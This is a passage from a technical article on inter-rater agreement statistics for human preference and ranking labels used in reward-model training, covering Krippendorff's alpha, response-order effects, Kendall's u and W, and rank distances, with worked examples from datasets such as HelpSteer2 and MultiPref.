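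In simulations, this coefficient usually performed better than S, Scott's pi and Fleiss' kappa, especially when one label was much more common than the others. Its advantage over pi and Fleiss' kappa grew when the weights penalized small disagreements less, and often when more ratings were missing. S sometimes did best in small samples with missing data and weights that penalized small disagreements lightly. Van Oest and Girard interpret the coefficient as the probability that two raters both assign the correct label without guessing. This interpretation again makes little sense for preferences that have no correct label. If a developer has deleted disagreements, a better estimate of label proportions can't recover them.

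The other approach estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from each source. ten Hove and her coauthors use the model

rating = overall mean + item effect + rater effect + remainder.

The effects have variances σ_τ² for items, σ_ρ² for raters and σ_ε² for the remainder, which combines random error with any tendency of a rater to favour particular items. Squared-difference alpha counts all rater effects as error. With separate estimates, the analyst can choose between two intraclass correlations:

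agreement = σ_τ² / (σ_τ² + σ_ρ² + σ_ε²),

consistency = σ_τ² / (σ_τ² + σ_ε²).

If the item, rater and residual variances are 2, 0.5 and 1.5, agreement is 0.50 and consistency is 0.57. Consistency is higher because it excludes differences in how high each rater scores on average. Separating rater variance from residual variance requires raters whose items partly overlap. If every item has a different set of raters, you can't tell from the data whether a high score reflects a generous rater or an unusual reaction to that item.

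We can use the same variances to predict the effect of collecting more ratings. Averaging three raters per item divides the two error variances by 3, which raises agreement from 0.50 to 2/(2 + 2/3), or 0.75. When the number of raters varies between items, the formula uses its harmonic mean, which gives more weight to items with few ratings. For the 80 comparisons with two ratings and 20 with five, the harmonic mean is 2.27, compared with an ordinary mean of 2.6. For consistency in an incomplete design, ten Hove and colleagues also add back part of the rater variance, because a generous rater raises the scores of only some items and so affects how they compare with the others.

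Standard analysis-of-variance software needs a complete table to estimate these components. Likelihood methods don't, because the likelihood for each item includes only the ratings it has. Ten Hove and colleagues used simulated ratings with planned gaps to compare three such methods against traditional analysis of variance: Bayesian estimation of a hierarchical model, maximum likelihood for a random-effects model, and maximum likelihood for a common-factor model. They varied the numbers of raters and subjects, the share of missing ratings and the sizes of the variances. They judged the methods on bias, total error, interval coverage, computing time and how often each method reached a solution. On all criteria, they preferred maximum likelihood for the random-effects model, with intervals from Monte Carlo simulation.

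The simulations are good evidence for helpfulness scores from a planned design, but they apply less directly to preference labels. They used continuous ratings, while a forced choice has only two values. Also, the rater effect in a signed preference model represents a tendency to favour the first or second response, not a tendency to give strong answers. A rater who often says "much better" in both directions can have an average near 0, so the model would put that habit in the remainder.

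Likelihood methods have another advantage when developers assign extra raters to items on which the first raters disagreed. Because that decision depends only on ratings already collected, the estimates remain valid in large samples if the model is correct and the original ratings stay in the data. HelpSteer2 kept only the three ratings that agreed best, which removed information the method needs.

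### How precise is the estimate?

Large, sparse datasets often contain little evidence about agreement. Suppose a developer has 10,000 forced-choice comparisons, of which 200 have two ratings, and the raters match on 70% of those 200. With balanced labels, the chance-corrected coefficient is 2 × 0.70 − 1 = 0.40. Its standard error is 2 × √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or 0.065, which gives a 95% interval of 0.40 ± 0.13. The 9,800 comparisons with one rating don't narrow this interval. Narrowing it to ± 0.05 would require about 1,300 comparisons with two ratings.

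This formula works for two ratings per comparison and a fixed chance baseline. For other designs, analysts often use a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data and recalculates the coefficient. Hughes found in simulations that the bootstrap recommended by Krippendorff generally produced confidence intervals that were far too narrow. For example, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 74% of the time.

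A likely reason is that Krippendorff's procedure draws individual pairs of ratings as if they were independent, although pairs from the same comparison are related. Suppose 100 comparisons have four ratings each, and raters are unanimous on half of them and split two to two on the other half. A third of the 600 pairs then disagree. Treating the pairs as independent gives a coefficient of 0.33 ± 0.08, while treating the comparisons as independent gives 0.33 ± 0.13. If the second interval is correct, the first would contain the true value only about 74% of the time. The match with Hughes's figure is a coincidence, but the example shows that treating pairs as independent can cause a shortfall this large.

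Hughes instead draws whole items with replacement, so all the ratings of a comparison enter or leave the sample together. He recalculates D_o for each new sample and keeps D_e fixed. For the nominal alpha of 0.74 in Krippendorff's 12-item example, this gives a 95% interval of 0.46 to 1.00. For the alpha of 0.13 in the running data set, the interval is about −0.20 to 0.57. Five comparisons are too few for the exact limits to mean much, but the interval is wide enough to suggest that the estimate of alpha is imprecise.

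Hughes justifies a fixed D_e by noting that rearranging the ratings doesn't change it. But drawing a different set of items can change the label frequencies, which matters when one label dominates. In the earlier table of 200 comparisons, raters agreed 85% of the time and 90% of their labels were "first better". With the same raw agreement, Scott's pi would be 0.29 if that share were 88% and −0.02 if it were 92%. Recalculating D_e as well is safer when labels are very uneven.

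Resampling whole items leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of raters, because the raters stay the same in every sample. If four people labelled most of the overlap set, the interval shows how much agreement might vary with other comparisons, but not with four other people. The random-effects model can include both kinds of variation, but it needs more than a handful of raters to estimate the variation between raters well.

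## Agreement on pairwise comparisons

The order of the two responses in a pair is usually arbitrary. If we swapped the responses in P3 of the running data set, the labels (−2, −2, −1) would become (+2, +2, +1). The raters' judgements and the differences between them would stay the same, but alpha with squared differences would fall from 0.58 to −0.02.

### Removing the effect of response order

The swap reverses every label on P3, so the distances between them stay the same and observed disagreement remains 20/11. Expected disagreement changes because alpha calculates it by pairing ratings from different comparisons. In the original order, the labels are spread over both halves of the scale, so two ratings drawn at random are often far apart. After the swap, nine of the 11 pairable ratings favour the second response, so expected disagreement drops from 4.33 to 1.78.

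The problem can be severe in files that list a preferred response first. Suppose raters A and B make 100 forced choices and agree on 80 of them, and the file always lists A's choice first. All of A's labels are then "first better", as are 80 of B's, so 90% of the pooled labels are the same. Chance agreement is therefore 82%, which is higher than the observed 80%, and alpha is about −0.11.

The remedy is to enter every comparison twice, once in each order, with the signs reversed in the second copy. Each label then appears as often as its opposite, and the choice of order can't affect the result. This also makes Krippendorff's rank-based distance symmetric around a tie, which it generally isn't when one side of the scale has more ratings.

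The same approach works for direction agreement, where alpha was 0.41 with ties as a third label. Of the 11 pairable ratings, four favour the first response, six favour the second and one is a tie, so expected disagreement is 68/110. Raters disagree only on P2 and P4, so observed disagreement is 4/11.

| Distance | As listed | P3 swapped | Both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal, five labels | 0.13 | −0.03 | 0.11 |
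| Direction only, ties as a third label | 0.41 | −0.05 | 0.40 |
| Squared difference | 0.58 | −0.02 | 0.57 |

The copies add no new evidence, so a bootstrap should draw both copies of a comparison together. They also make alpha slightly too high in small samples, because the pool of ratings used to compute expected disagreement includes each rating's reversed copy. The formulas derived below avoid this bias and give an alpha of 0.55 instead of 0.57 for squared differences on the running data set.

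Labels nearly balance when there are many comparisons in random order. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected direct preferences for the HelpSteer2 responses on a scale from −3 to +3 with no tie option. Raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of comparisons and the first in 36.5%, and the mean label was 0.06 with a standard deviation of 1.72. An imbalance this small would change a squared-difference alpha by less than 0.001. Raters may have favoured whichever response they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

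If all the raters saw the responses in the same order, entering both orders can make a shared habit of picking one position look like a shared preference. The careless raters from the earlier example, who picked "first" 90% of the time without reading, agreed on 82% of comparisons. Their ordinary alpha is about 0, but entering both orders sets chance agreement at 50% and raises their alpha to 0.64.

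Randomising the order of the responses separately for each rater solves this. The two careless raters then choose the same response only half the time, and the coefficient returns to 0. The analyst must first convert all labels to a common order, since "left" can mean a different response for each rater. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), a study of image generators, had three annotators compare the same 400 pairs of images, with left-right positions randomised independently for each annotator. It converted each choice to the preferred model before measuring agreement.

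Coding labels by model makes sense for comparing two models, but it also affects the chance baseline. If one model usually wins, ordinary alpha measures whether raters agree on the exceptions, while alpha with both orders entered measures whether they agree on the better response. If two raters agree on 80% of forced choices and each prefers the new model 80% of the time, ordinary alpha is 0.38 and alpha with both orders entered is 0.60. The second measure is usually the relevant one for a reward model's training data, because the reward model's input doesn't identify which model wrote a response.

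### Forced choices and Kendall's u

Once both orders are in the data, half of all forced choices favour the first response and half favour the second. Two randomly paired choices therefore match half the time. If A is the observed share of matching pairs of ratings, then with many comparisons

alpha = (A − 1/2) / (1 − 1/2) = 2A − 1.

Agreement of 75% becomes 0.50, and 50% becomes 0. The formula gives the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree.

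Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith arrived at the same form in 1940 for experiments in which every judge compares every pair of objects. Let m be the number of judges, t the number of objects and p_ij the number of judges who prefer object i to object j. Their coefficient of agreement, as given in *The Effects of Object Shape, Fidelity, Color, and Luminance on Depth Perception* (2020), is

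u = 2S / (m(m − 1)/2 × t(t − 1)/2) − 1,

where S is the sum of p_ij(p_ij − 1)/2 over all ordered pairs of different objects.

If p_ij judges prefer i to j, they form p_ij(p_ij − 1)/2 agreeing pairs of judges. S is therefore the total number of agreements, and the denominator is the largest number possible. Dividing S by this maximum gives A, so u = 2A − 1. Suppose three judges compare responses X, Y and Z. All three prefer X to Y, two prefer X to Z, and two prefer Y to Z. These comparisons have 3, 1 and 1 agreeing pairs, so A is 5/9 and u is 0.11. The formula is worth checking before copying it from a secondary source, because *From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024), a study of where people prefer labels on maps, prints the number of objects where the number of judges should be.

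The lowest possible u depends on the number of judges, m. According to R Documentation's *kendall.u*, it is −1/(m − 1) when m is even and −1/m when m is odd. Two judges can disagree on every comparison, which gives a u of −1, but at least two of any three judges must agree on a forced choice, so u can't fall below −1/3. The same limits apply to the matching version of alpha, so a value of −0.3 is mild disagreement for two raters but nearly the most disagreement possible for three.

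The usual chi-square test for u checks only whether agreement is better than chance, which is as weak a requirement here as it was for alpha. With two ratings on each of 10,000 comparisons, agreement of 52.5% is five standard errors above chance, although u is only 0.05. A u near 0 can also occur when half the judges strongly prefer one response and half strongly prefer the other, so it doesn't prove that people see the responses as equivalent.

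In its original form, u requires the same number of judgements for every pair of objects. Preference data rarely satisfy this, but analysts can calculate the share of rater pairs that agree on each comparison and then combine these shares. *JudgeProfile* (2026) uses this calculation to measure agreement between language models acting as judges. It also distinguishes between averaging the agreement rates of all pairs of judges and pooling their comparisons. Averaging is risky in sparse data because two raters who share a single comparison count as much as two who share 500.

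Ties don't fit easily into u. In an example from Real Statistics' *Kendall’s coefficient of agreement u for paired comparisons*, eight food critics compare factors in choosing a restaurant, and a critic who considers two factors equally important gives each half a point. If two critics both declare a tie, each factor gets a total of one point, which is also the result if they make opposite choices. A coefficient calculated from the totals therefore doesn't distinguish agreement on a tie from disagreement, so data with ties need either a third label or a signed scale.

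### Signed labels and squared differences

For signed labels, let x and y be two raters' labels of the same comparison, and let E stand for the average over all such pairs with both orders entered. With squared differences, the derivation is as follows:

1. Observed disagreement is E[(x − y)²] = E[x²] + E[y²] − 2E[xy]. Each pair of ratings appears in both orders, so E[x²] = E[y²] and D_o = 2E[x²] − 2E[xy].
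2. Entering both orders makes the average label exactly 0. For ratings from different comparisons, the average product is therefore also 0 in a large sample, and D_e = 2E[x²].
3. Dividing and subtracting from 1 gives

alpha = E[xy] / E[x²].

The product xy is positive if the raters prefer the same response, negative if they prefer opposite responses and zero if either calls a tie. Strong preferences have much more influence than weak ones, because two labels of +2 add 4 to the total and two labels of +1 add 1.

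In the running data set, the products average 2 on P1, −1 on P2, 8/3 on P3, 0 on P4 and 1 on P5. Weighting these averages by number of ratings, as alpha does, gives E[xy] = 12/11. The squared labels average 22/11, so alpha is 12/22, or 0.55. Changing the sign of all of P3's labels leaves its products the same. For forced choices coded −1 and +1, every squared label is 1 and E[xy] is the share of matches minus the share of mismatches, which is 2A − 1 again.

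With direction labels of −1, 0 and +1, the formula becomes

alpha = (share of pairs that prefer the same response − share that prefer opposite responses) / share of ratings that are not ties.

This version penalizes reversals more heavily than the nominal version with three labels, because −1 and +1 are two steps apart and a tie is one step from either. In the running data set, same-direction pairs have 7/11 of the weight, reversals have 2/11, and 10/11 of the ratings are not ties, so alpha is (7/11 − 2/11) / (10/11) = 0.50. The nominal version gave 0.40 with both orders entered, because it penalizes the tie on P4 as much as the reversal on P2.

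We can also use the formula to check published results. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's direct comparisons, raters agreed 59% of the time, or 81% if cases where at least one rater had no preference also count as agreement. Raters therefore had opposite preferences in 19% of comparisons, and exactly one rater had no preference in 22%. Since 20% of all ratings were "neither" (no preference), both raters must have chosen it in about 9% of comparisons, which leaves 50% where they preferred the same response. The formula gives (0.50 − 0.19)/0.80 = 0.39, close to the weighted kappa of 0.40 that they report.

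### Preferences derived from separate scores

Analysts derive preferences from separate scores by subtracting the first response's score from the second's, so a rater who gives the first response 2 and the second 4 has a derived preference of +2. Dsouza and Kovatchev cap these differences at two points in either direction to match the scale they use for direct comparisons.

Subtracting scores produces ties because the scoring scale is coarse. If a rater values two responses at 2.6 and 3.4, both round to 3 and the derived label is a tie. If the values are 3.4 and 3.6, the scores are 3 and 4 and the derived label is a preference, although the gap is much smaller. Such ties can lose information about preferences. The raters for HelpSteer2-Preference scored both responses and then compared them directly. When the two helpfulness scores were equal, the combined direct labels still favoured one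 response in 45.5% of cases.

A preference derived from two scores contains the errors of both. Suppose response quality has a variance of 1 and each score has an independent error with a variance of 1. The intraclass correlation for single scores is then 1/2. Two responses to the same prompt are often similar in quality, because some prompts are easier than others. If their qualities have a correlation of 0.5, the difference in quality has a variance of 1, while the two errors together have a variance of 2. The intraclass correlation of the derived preferences is therefore only 1/3.

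Subtracting one score from the other cancels errors that affect both equally. If half of the error variance in this example comes from some raters being more generous than others, subtraction removes that half and the intraclass correlation returns to 0.50. To make use of this, HelpSteer2 had raters score the two responses to a prompt one after the other, and found that this helped them keep their scores consistent with how much better one response was.

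Evidence is mixed on whether derived preferences are less reliable in practice. Quadratic weighted kappa was 0.489 for the raw direct labels in HelpSteer2-Preference, compared with 0.389 for the preferences that Zhang and colleagues derived from HelpSteer2 scores. The comparison is informative because the same annotation project produced both kinds of label. However, the direct scale had three strengths of preference and no tie, while the derived scale had two strengths and a tie, and this difference may account for part of the gap.

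In Dsouza and Kovatchev's data, weighted kappa for the direction of preference was 0.38 when preferences were derived from separate scores, almost the same as when raters gave them directly. However, with separate scores, raters preferred opposite responses less often (14% of comparisons, versus 19% with direct labels), and exactly one rater was neutral more often (32% versus 22%).

Raters also disagreed on different comparisons in the two formats. The size of their disagreement in one format had a correlation of only 0.2 with its size in the other. When Dsouza and Kovatchev combined all four labels for each comparison, alpha was 0.45, compared with 0.44 for the direct labels alone. These results suggest that analysts shouldn't treat a derived preference as a repeat of a direct one. A team that switches from scores to direct comparisons halfway through a project should report agreement separately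 for each format.

### Agreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

MultiPref and HelpSteer2 are useful examples because Zhang and colleagues had access to the individual labels, including those that the public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out. In MultiPref, two experts and two ordinary crowdworkers labelled each comparison. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that the full dataset has 10,461 comparisons and defines an expert as someone with a graduate degree in the relevant field. It counts 227 raters, while Zhang and colleagues count 189. By either count, a typical rater labelled only about 2% of the comparisons. *ResponseRank* removed long responses, and 26% of the labels on the remaining comparisons were ties.

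Zhang and colleagues report a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, which had three to five raters per comparison. As shown earlier, kappa depends on which rater goes in which column. Zhang and colleagues built their matrix of disagreements from all permutations of raters and responses, so it includes every pair of ratings in both rater orders and both response orders. If they calculated kappa from the same arrangement, its two columns have identical label frequencies and a mean of zero. Kappa then equals E[xy]/E[x²], the same ratio as alpha when every comparison has the same number of ratings.

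Pooling all pairs of raters may lower both kappa values. In MultiPref, four of the six rater pairs on each comparison combine an expert with a crowdworker. If kappa were 0.35 within each group and 0.23 between them, the pooled value would be about 0.27, so a low pooled value could partly reflect different standards in the two groups. HelpSteer2 assigned extra raters to disputed comparisons, so pooling by pairs gives those comparisons more weight and probably lowers kappa.

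The two datasets also differ in how often preferences diverge. Zhang and colleagues call a comparison diverging if its raters disagree about which response is better, unless all the labels are ties or slight preferences. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons diverge. P2 in the running dataset (+1, −1) would not count as diverging, even though its raters prefer opposite responses, because both preferences are slight.

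A stricter category requires at least one significant preference for each response. It includes 11% of MultiPref comparisons and 15% of HelpSteer2 comparisons, even though MultiPref has more disagreement overall. This difference may reflect how the datasets define "significant" as much as how the raters differ. In HelpSteer2 it means a two-point gap in scores, while MultiPref raters chose the label themselves.

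The share of diverging comparisons also depends on the number of raters. Suppose every rater has an independent 10% chance of preferring the less popular response. Two raters will split on 18% of comparisons, three on 27% and four on 34%. The share of rater pairs that disagree remains 18%, and alpha remains 0.64. The diverging share is useful for finding comparisons to examine but is a poor basis for comparing datasets with different numbers of raters.

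### Other preference data on the same scale

When raters must choose between two responses, raw agreement A can be corrected for chance with 2A − 1. *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data in several languages, reports nearly 80% agreement between human annotators on 300 samples and compares this with a range of 60% to 75%. If raters always had to choose a response, these figures become about 0.60 (with a 95% interval of roughly ±0.09) and 0.20 to 0.50. Human and language model annotators agreed up to 90.33% of the time, or 0.81 after the same correction.

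The conversion is less straightforward when ties are allowed. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards*, the three pairs of annotators agreed on an average of 83.8% of the image pairs where neither chose a tie, which converts to 0.68 if chance agreement is 50%. Fleiss' kappa with ties as a third label was only 0.49. This value is lower partly because it includes disagreements about ties, which the percentage leaves out. It also uses a different chance baseline, because the labels identify the preferred model and every annotator favoured the newly trained models. If 70% of choices had gone to those models, chance agreement without ties would have been 58%, and 83.8% would have converted to 0.61.

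The table below lists each coefficient with the percentage agreement on a forced choice that would give the same value. For signed scales, this percentage is only a reference point, not the share of raters who preferred the same response.

| Data | Labels | Coefficient | Equivalent forced-choice agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Five, with ties | 0.268 | 63% |
| HelpSteer2 | Derived from scores | 0.389 | 69% |
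| Dsouza and Kovatchev, direct labels | Five, with ties | 0.44 | 72% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, raw | Six, no tie | 0.489 | 74% |
| *TaP* | Preference, assumed forced | about 0.60 | 80% |
| *Verifiable Visual Rewards* | Choices only, ties excluded | 0.68 | 84% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, filtered | Six, no tie | 0.878 | 94% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, filtered | Six, no tie | 0.890 | 95% |

The two HelpSteer2-Preference rows come from the same raters and differ only because of filtering. That difference is larger than the difference between any two unfiltered text datasets in the table, so HelpSteer3-Preference's 0.890 is not evidence that its raters agreed more than MultiPref's did.

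Differences in kappa within a dataset can also be misleading. In HelpSteer3-Preference, kappa was 0.857 for the multilingual comparisons and between 0.894 and 0.897 for the general, science and coding ones. But the multilingual raters also gave weaker preferences. Their final labels had a standard deviation of 1.70, compared with 2.04 for the general ones. Since E[x²] is the denominator of the coefficient, weaker preferences lower kappa even if raters differ by the same amount. Calculated from the published figures, the average squared difference between two raters was roughly 0.9 in both subsets. Wang and colleagues suggest that the multilingual raters, who worked for a different vendor, may have been more inclined to hedge, or that their prompts were easier and produced responses of more similar quality. Either explanation could account for the lower kappa without any increase in disagreement.

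## Agreement on rankings of several responses

A rater who has read four responses to a prompt can rank them all with little extra reading, and the ranking yields six pairwise comparisons instead of one. OpenAI collected training data for the InstructGPT reward model this way to save time. Most later developers have asked for single comparisons, but researchers still use rankings to evaluate models. An analyst can split a ranking into pairwise comparisons or treat it as a single label. Treating it as a single label requires a measure of distance between rankings.

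### From a ranking to training comparisons

InstructGPT's raters first scored each response from 1 to 7 for overall quality, then ranked all the responses to the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged ties between responses of similar quality but dropped the tied pairs before training the reward model. If a rater puts A first, B and C joint second and D last, five comparisons remain: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over D and C over D.

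The training loss divides by K(K − 1)/2, the number of comparisons in a ranking of K responses, so a prompt with nine responses doesn't count six times as much as one with four.

OpenAI also used rankings to select raters. Applicants ranked several responses to each prompt, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own labels, using a soft cut-off of 75% agreement on comparisons. Screening doesn't seem to explain how well the raters agreed with each other, because the separate group, who took no screening test, agreed slightly more often.

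### Distances between two rankings

Kendall's distance is the number of response pairs that two rankings put in opposite order. The rankings ABCD and BACD, written from best to worst, differ only on A and B, so their distance is 1. For four responses, the largest possible distance is 6. Two random rankings disagree on half of the pairs on average, a distance of 3.

Spearman's distance is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Between ABCD and BACD, A and B each move one place, so the distance is 1 + 1 = 2. The average distance between two random rankings of K responses is K(K² − 1)/6, which is 10 for four responses.

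Dividing a distance by its average for random rankings and subtracting the result from 1 gives an agreement score. Two rankings that differ only by a swap of neighbours score 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 with Kendall's distance and 1 − 2/10 = 0.80 with Spearman's. These scores are the rank correlations Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho. *Metric Match* (2026), a paper on the reliability of language model judges, defines tau equivalently as the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs.

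James warns that two raters can be perfectly correlated without agreeing, since one may always score higher. This can't happen with complete rankings without ties, because every rater uses each rank exactly once. But if an analyst derives the rankings from separate scores, one rater's scores may still be consistently higher, and the rankings won't show the difference.

Neither distance depends on where in the ranking a swap occurs. Swapping the best two responses gives the same distance as swapping the worst two, although only the first swap changes the winner. This matters if a developer keeps only the best response, for example as a model answer in further training.

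A top-weighted distance counts disagreements near the top of the ranking more heavily. One version replaces ranks 1, 2, 3 and 4 with their reciprocals (1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4) before squaring the differences, and it averages 0.68 for random rankings. The extreme version depends only on which response each rater puts first. It is 0 if both choose the same response and 1 otherwise, and it averages 0.75 for random rankings. The table gives the agreement score for several differences between two rankings.

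| Responses swapped | Kendall | Spearman | Reciprocal ranks | Winner only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.26 | −0.33 |
| 2nd and 3rd | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 3rd and 4th | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 1st and 4th | −0.67 | −0.80 | −0.66 | −0.33 |

The winner-only distance suits tasks in which raters pick only the best of several responses. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early study of the method behind InstructGPT, reports that the researchers agreed with each other on the best of four responses about 60% of the time. Chance agreement is 25%, so this corrects to (0.60 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.47. The researchers agreed with their hired labellers on 38% of choices when judging sentiment and 46% when judging summaries, or 0.17 and 0.28 after correction.

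### A whole ranking as the label in alpha

To compute alpha for rankings, the analyst treats each prompt as an item and each rater's complete ranking as one label. Observed disagreement is the average distance between rankings of responses to the same prompt. Suppose three raters rank the responses to prompt Q1 as ABCD, ABDC and BACD, and two others rank the responses to Q2 as DBCA and BCDA.

The usual method of computing expected disagreement pairs labels from the whole pool, including labels from different prompts. But response A to Q1 is unrelated to response A to Q2, so the result depends on how the responses are lettered. With Kendall's distance, pooling the five rankings gives an expected disagreement of 2.8 and an alpha of 0.43. Swapping the letters A and D on Q2 would leave the raters' judgements unchanged but lower expected disagreement to 1.4 and alpha to −0.14.

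The solution is to average over every possible relabelling of the responses within each prompt. For rankings without ties, expected disagreement then equals the average distance between random rankings. With Kendall's distance and four responses, this average is 3. For two responses, the procedure is the same as entering every comparison in both orders, as in the previous section.

| Distance | Average on Q1 | Average on Q2 | D_o | D_e | Alpha |
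|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 2.67 | 6.00 | 4.00 | 10.00 | 0.60 |
| Kendall | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 3.00 | 0.47 |
| Reciprocal ranks | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Winner only | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 | −0.07 |

As before, D_o weights each prompt by its number of raters. The raters agree fairly well on the overall order but no better than chance on which response is best. A developer who trains on all the comparisons could reasonably report 0.47, but that figure would mislead someone who uses only the winners.

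With Kendall's distance, alpha equals the forced-choice coefficient from the previous section. The raters of each prompt disagree on the order of 1.6 of the six pairs on average, so they agree on 73% of pairs, which again gives a coefficient of 2 × 0.733 − 1 = 0.47. If the number of responses varies between prompts, each distance should first be divided by its average for random rankings. Otherwise, prompts with nine responses, where that average is 18, will dominate those with four.

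Some researchers instead treat each response as an item and its rank as the label. *Graph2Counsel* (2026), a study of synthetic counselling dialogues, had experts rank dialogues from several datasets and computed ordinal alpha on the datasets' ranks. When all the ranks go into one table, this method is almost the same as alpha with Spearman's distance, because every rank is equally common. For Q1 and Q2 it gives 0.62, compared with 0.60 for Spearman's distance, because of the small-sample correction.

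*Graph2Counsel* reports an alpha of about 0.70 on most criteria and concludes that when one expert judged its dialogue the best for a session, others tended to agree. However, if one dataset's dialogues are nearly always the best, experts can reach a high alpha by ranking the datasets in the same order every time. The coefficient doesn't show whether they agreed on the sessions where the usual order changed.

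### Kendall's W

Kendall's W, or the coefficient of concordance, measures agreement among any number of raters who rank the same responses. Kendall and Babington Smith introduced it in 1939, a year before their coefficient u for paired comparisons. For m raters and K responses,

W = 12S / (m²(K³ − K)),

where S is found by adding up each response's ranks, subtracting the mean of these totals from each one, and summing the squares. If raters agree, the totals are far apart, and if they disagree, the totals are similar.

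On Q1, the raters gave A ranks of 1, 1 and 2, for a total of 4. The totals for B, C and D are 5, 10 and 11. The mean of the four totals is 7.5, and their squared deviations from it sum to S = 37, so W = 12 × 37/(9 × 60) = 0.82. W is 1 when the raters are unanimous and 0 when all the totals are equal.

W isn't corrected for chance. Its average for random rankings is 1/m, or 0.50 for two raters and 0.33 for three, so values from prompts with different numbers of raters aren't comparable. The remedy is to convert W into the average Spearman correlation between pairs of raters:

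average rho = (mW − 1)/(m − 1).

This gives 0.73 for Q1. With an average rho of 0.40, W is 0.70 for two raters but 0.52 for five.

W also needs complete rankings, because a response's total is meaningful only if every rater ranked it against the same alternatives. If a rater sees only A, C and D and puts D last, D gets rank 3, though it might have ranked fourth had B been included. A version of W exists for balanced designs, in which every rater ranks the same number of responses, the same number of raters rank each response, and every pair of responses appears together equally often. Random assignment rarely produces such a design.

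Most preference data have complete rankings within a prompt, since each rater usually ranks every response shown. The data are sparse because raters don't all rank the same prompts. Adding up the ranks of response A across prompts makes no sense, so analysts can instead calculate W for each prompt, convert it to average rho and average the results. If they weight each prompt by its number of raters, they get alpha with Spearman's distance, which is (3 × 0.73 + 2 × 0.40)/5 = 0.60 for Q1 and Q2.

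### Ties and partial rankings

Kendall's distance doesn't cover the case where one rater puts A above B and the other ties them. In 1959, John Kemeny proposed a distance that counts this as half a reversal. On the scale used here, each pair of responses adds 1 if the raters order it in opposite ways, 0.5 if only one of them ties it, and 0 if they agree on the order or both tie it. The distance between ABCD and a ranking with A first, B and C tied, and D last is therefore 0.5.

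Ties also lower expected disagreement slightly when both raters use them. If two raters tie shares t₁ and t₂ of the pairs, the average disagreement per pair under random relabelling is (1 − t₁t₂)/2. For example, when each rater ties one of the six pairs, expected disagreement over all six is 2.92 instead of 3.

A rater who ties all four responses is 3 away from any ranking without ties. This is also the average distance between random rankings, so the rater's agreement is zero. With Spearman's distance, all four responses get a rank of 2.5, which puts the rater 5 away from any ranking without ties, while two random rankings are 10 apart on average. An analyst who kept 10 as the baseline would give the rater an agreement of 0.50 for expressing no preference. Computing the baseline by relabelling the rankings that raters actually gave avoids this error.

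Partial rankings, in which the rater leaves some responses unordered, need different treatment because the missing order is unknown. A rater who only picks A as the best of four responses may not consider the other three equal. Counting them as tied would put this choice at a distance of 1.5 from the ranking ABCD, although the two do not conflict. A better method is to count only the pairs that both raters ordered, which here are A against B, C and D.

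This method works poorly if all the raters only pick a winner. Two raters who choose the same response agree on three pairs, but two who choose different responses share only one pair, and they disagree on it. If raters choose the same winner 60% of the time, they agree on 82% of the shared pairs, which converts to 0.64. The winner-only distance gives 0.47 for the same data and is the safer choice.

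### Comparisons from one ranking are not independent

Splitting rankings into pairwise comparisons makes a dataset look larger than it is, although it doesn't bias alpha. If a rater ranks A above B and B above C, the preference for A over C follows. Ranking four responses without ties gives six comparisons. Six independent comparisons would have 64 possible outcomes, but only 24 of these form a ranking. The comparisons also share responses. In a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight of the 36 comparisons, so a rater who misreads one response can get eight comparisons wrong.

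Random rankings show the minimum effect of this dependence. The variance of Kendall's tau for two unrelated rankings of K responses is 2(2K + 5)/(9K(K − 1)). If all the comparisons were independent, it would be 2/(K(K − 1)).

| Responses ranked | Comparisons | Variance if independent | Actual variance | Equivalent independent comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.167 | 0.241 | 4 |
| 9 | 36 | 0.028 | 0.071 | 14 |

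A confidence interval computed as if the comparisons were separate items should be widened by a factor of 1.2 for four responses and 1.6 for nine.

Treating comparisons from the same prompt as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow, and the error is larger when some prompts are easier than others. Suppose two raters rank nine responses to each of 100 prompts. They agree perfectly on half of the prompts and rank at random on the other half, so alpha is about 0.50. Treating the 3,600 comparisons as independent gives a 95% interval of ±0.03, but using the variation in tau between prompts gives ±0.10. Resampling whole prompts, with all their rankings, also gives the wider interval.

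### Can the data choose the distance?

*Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (Braylan, Alonso and Lease, 2022) covers seven types of complex label, including ranked lists, translations, syntax trees and boxes drawn around objects in images. For each type, the researchers calculated alpha with several distance functions, using pairs of labels from different items to estimate expected disagreement.

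The ranking data consisted of 600 simulated lists for 100 items. Alpha was 0.54 with Spearman's correlation over the whole list and 0.49 with Kendall's. It fell to 0.20 with Kendall's correlation over only the top five ranks.

Braylan and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen distance function can add noise and hide agreement, and that the one with the highest alpha may not be the best. For boxes drawn on images, a simple distance between corner coordinates gave an alpha of 0.69, while a measure of overlap that specialists consider better gave 0.51. They also object that alpha compares only the average observed distance with the average distance expected by chance, so two hypothetical datasets can both have an alpha of 0.33 even though the observed and chance distances overlap heavily in one and hardly at all in the other.

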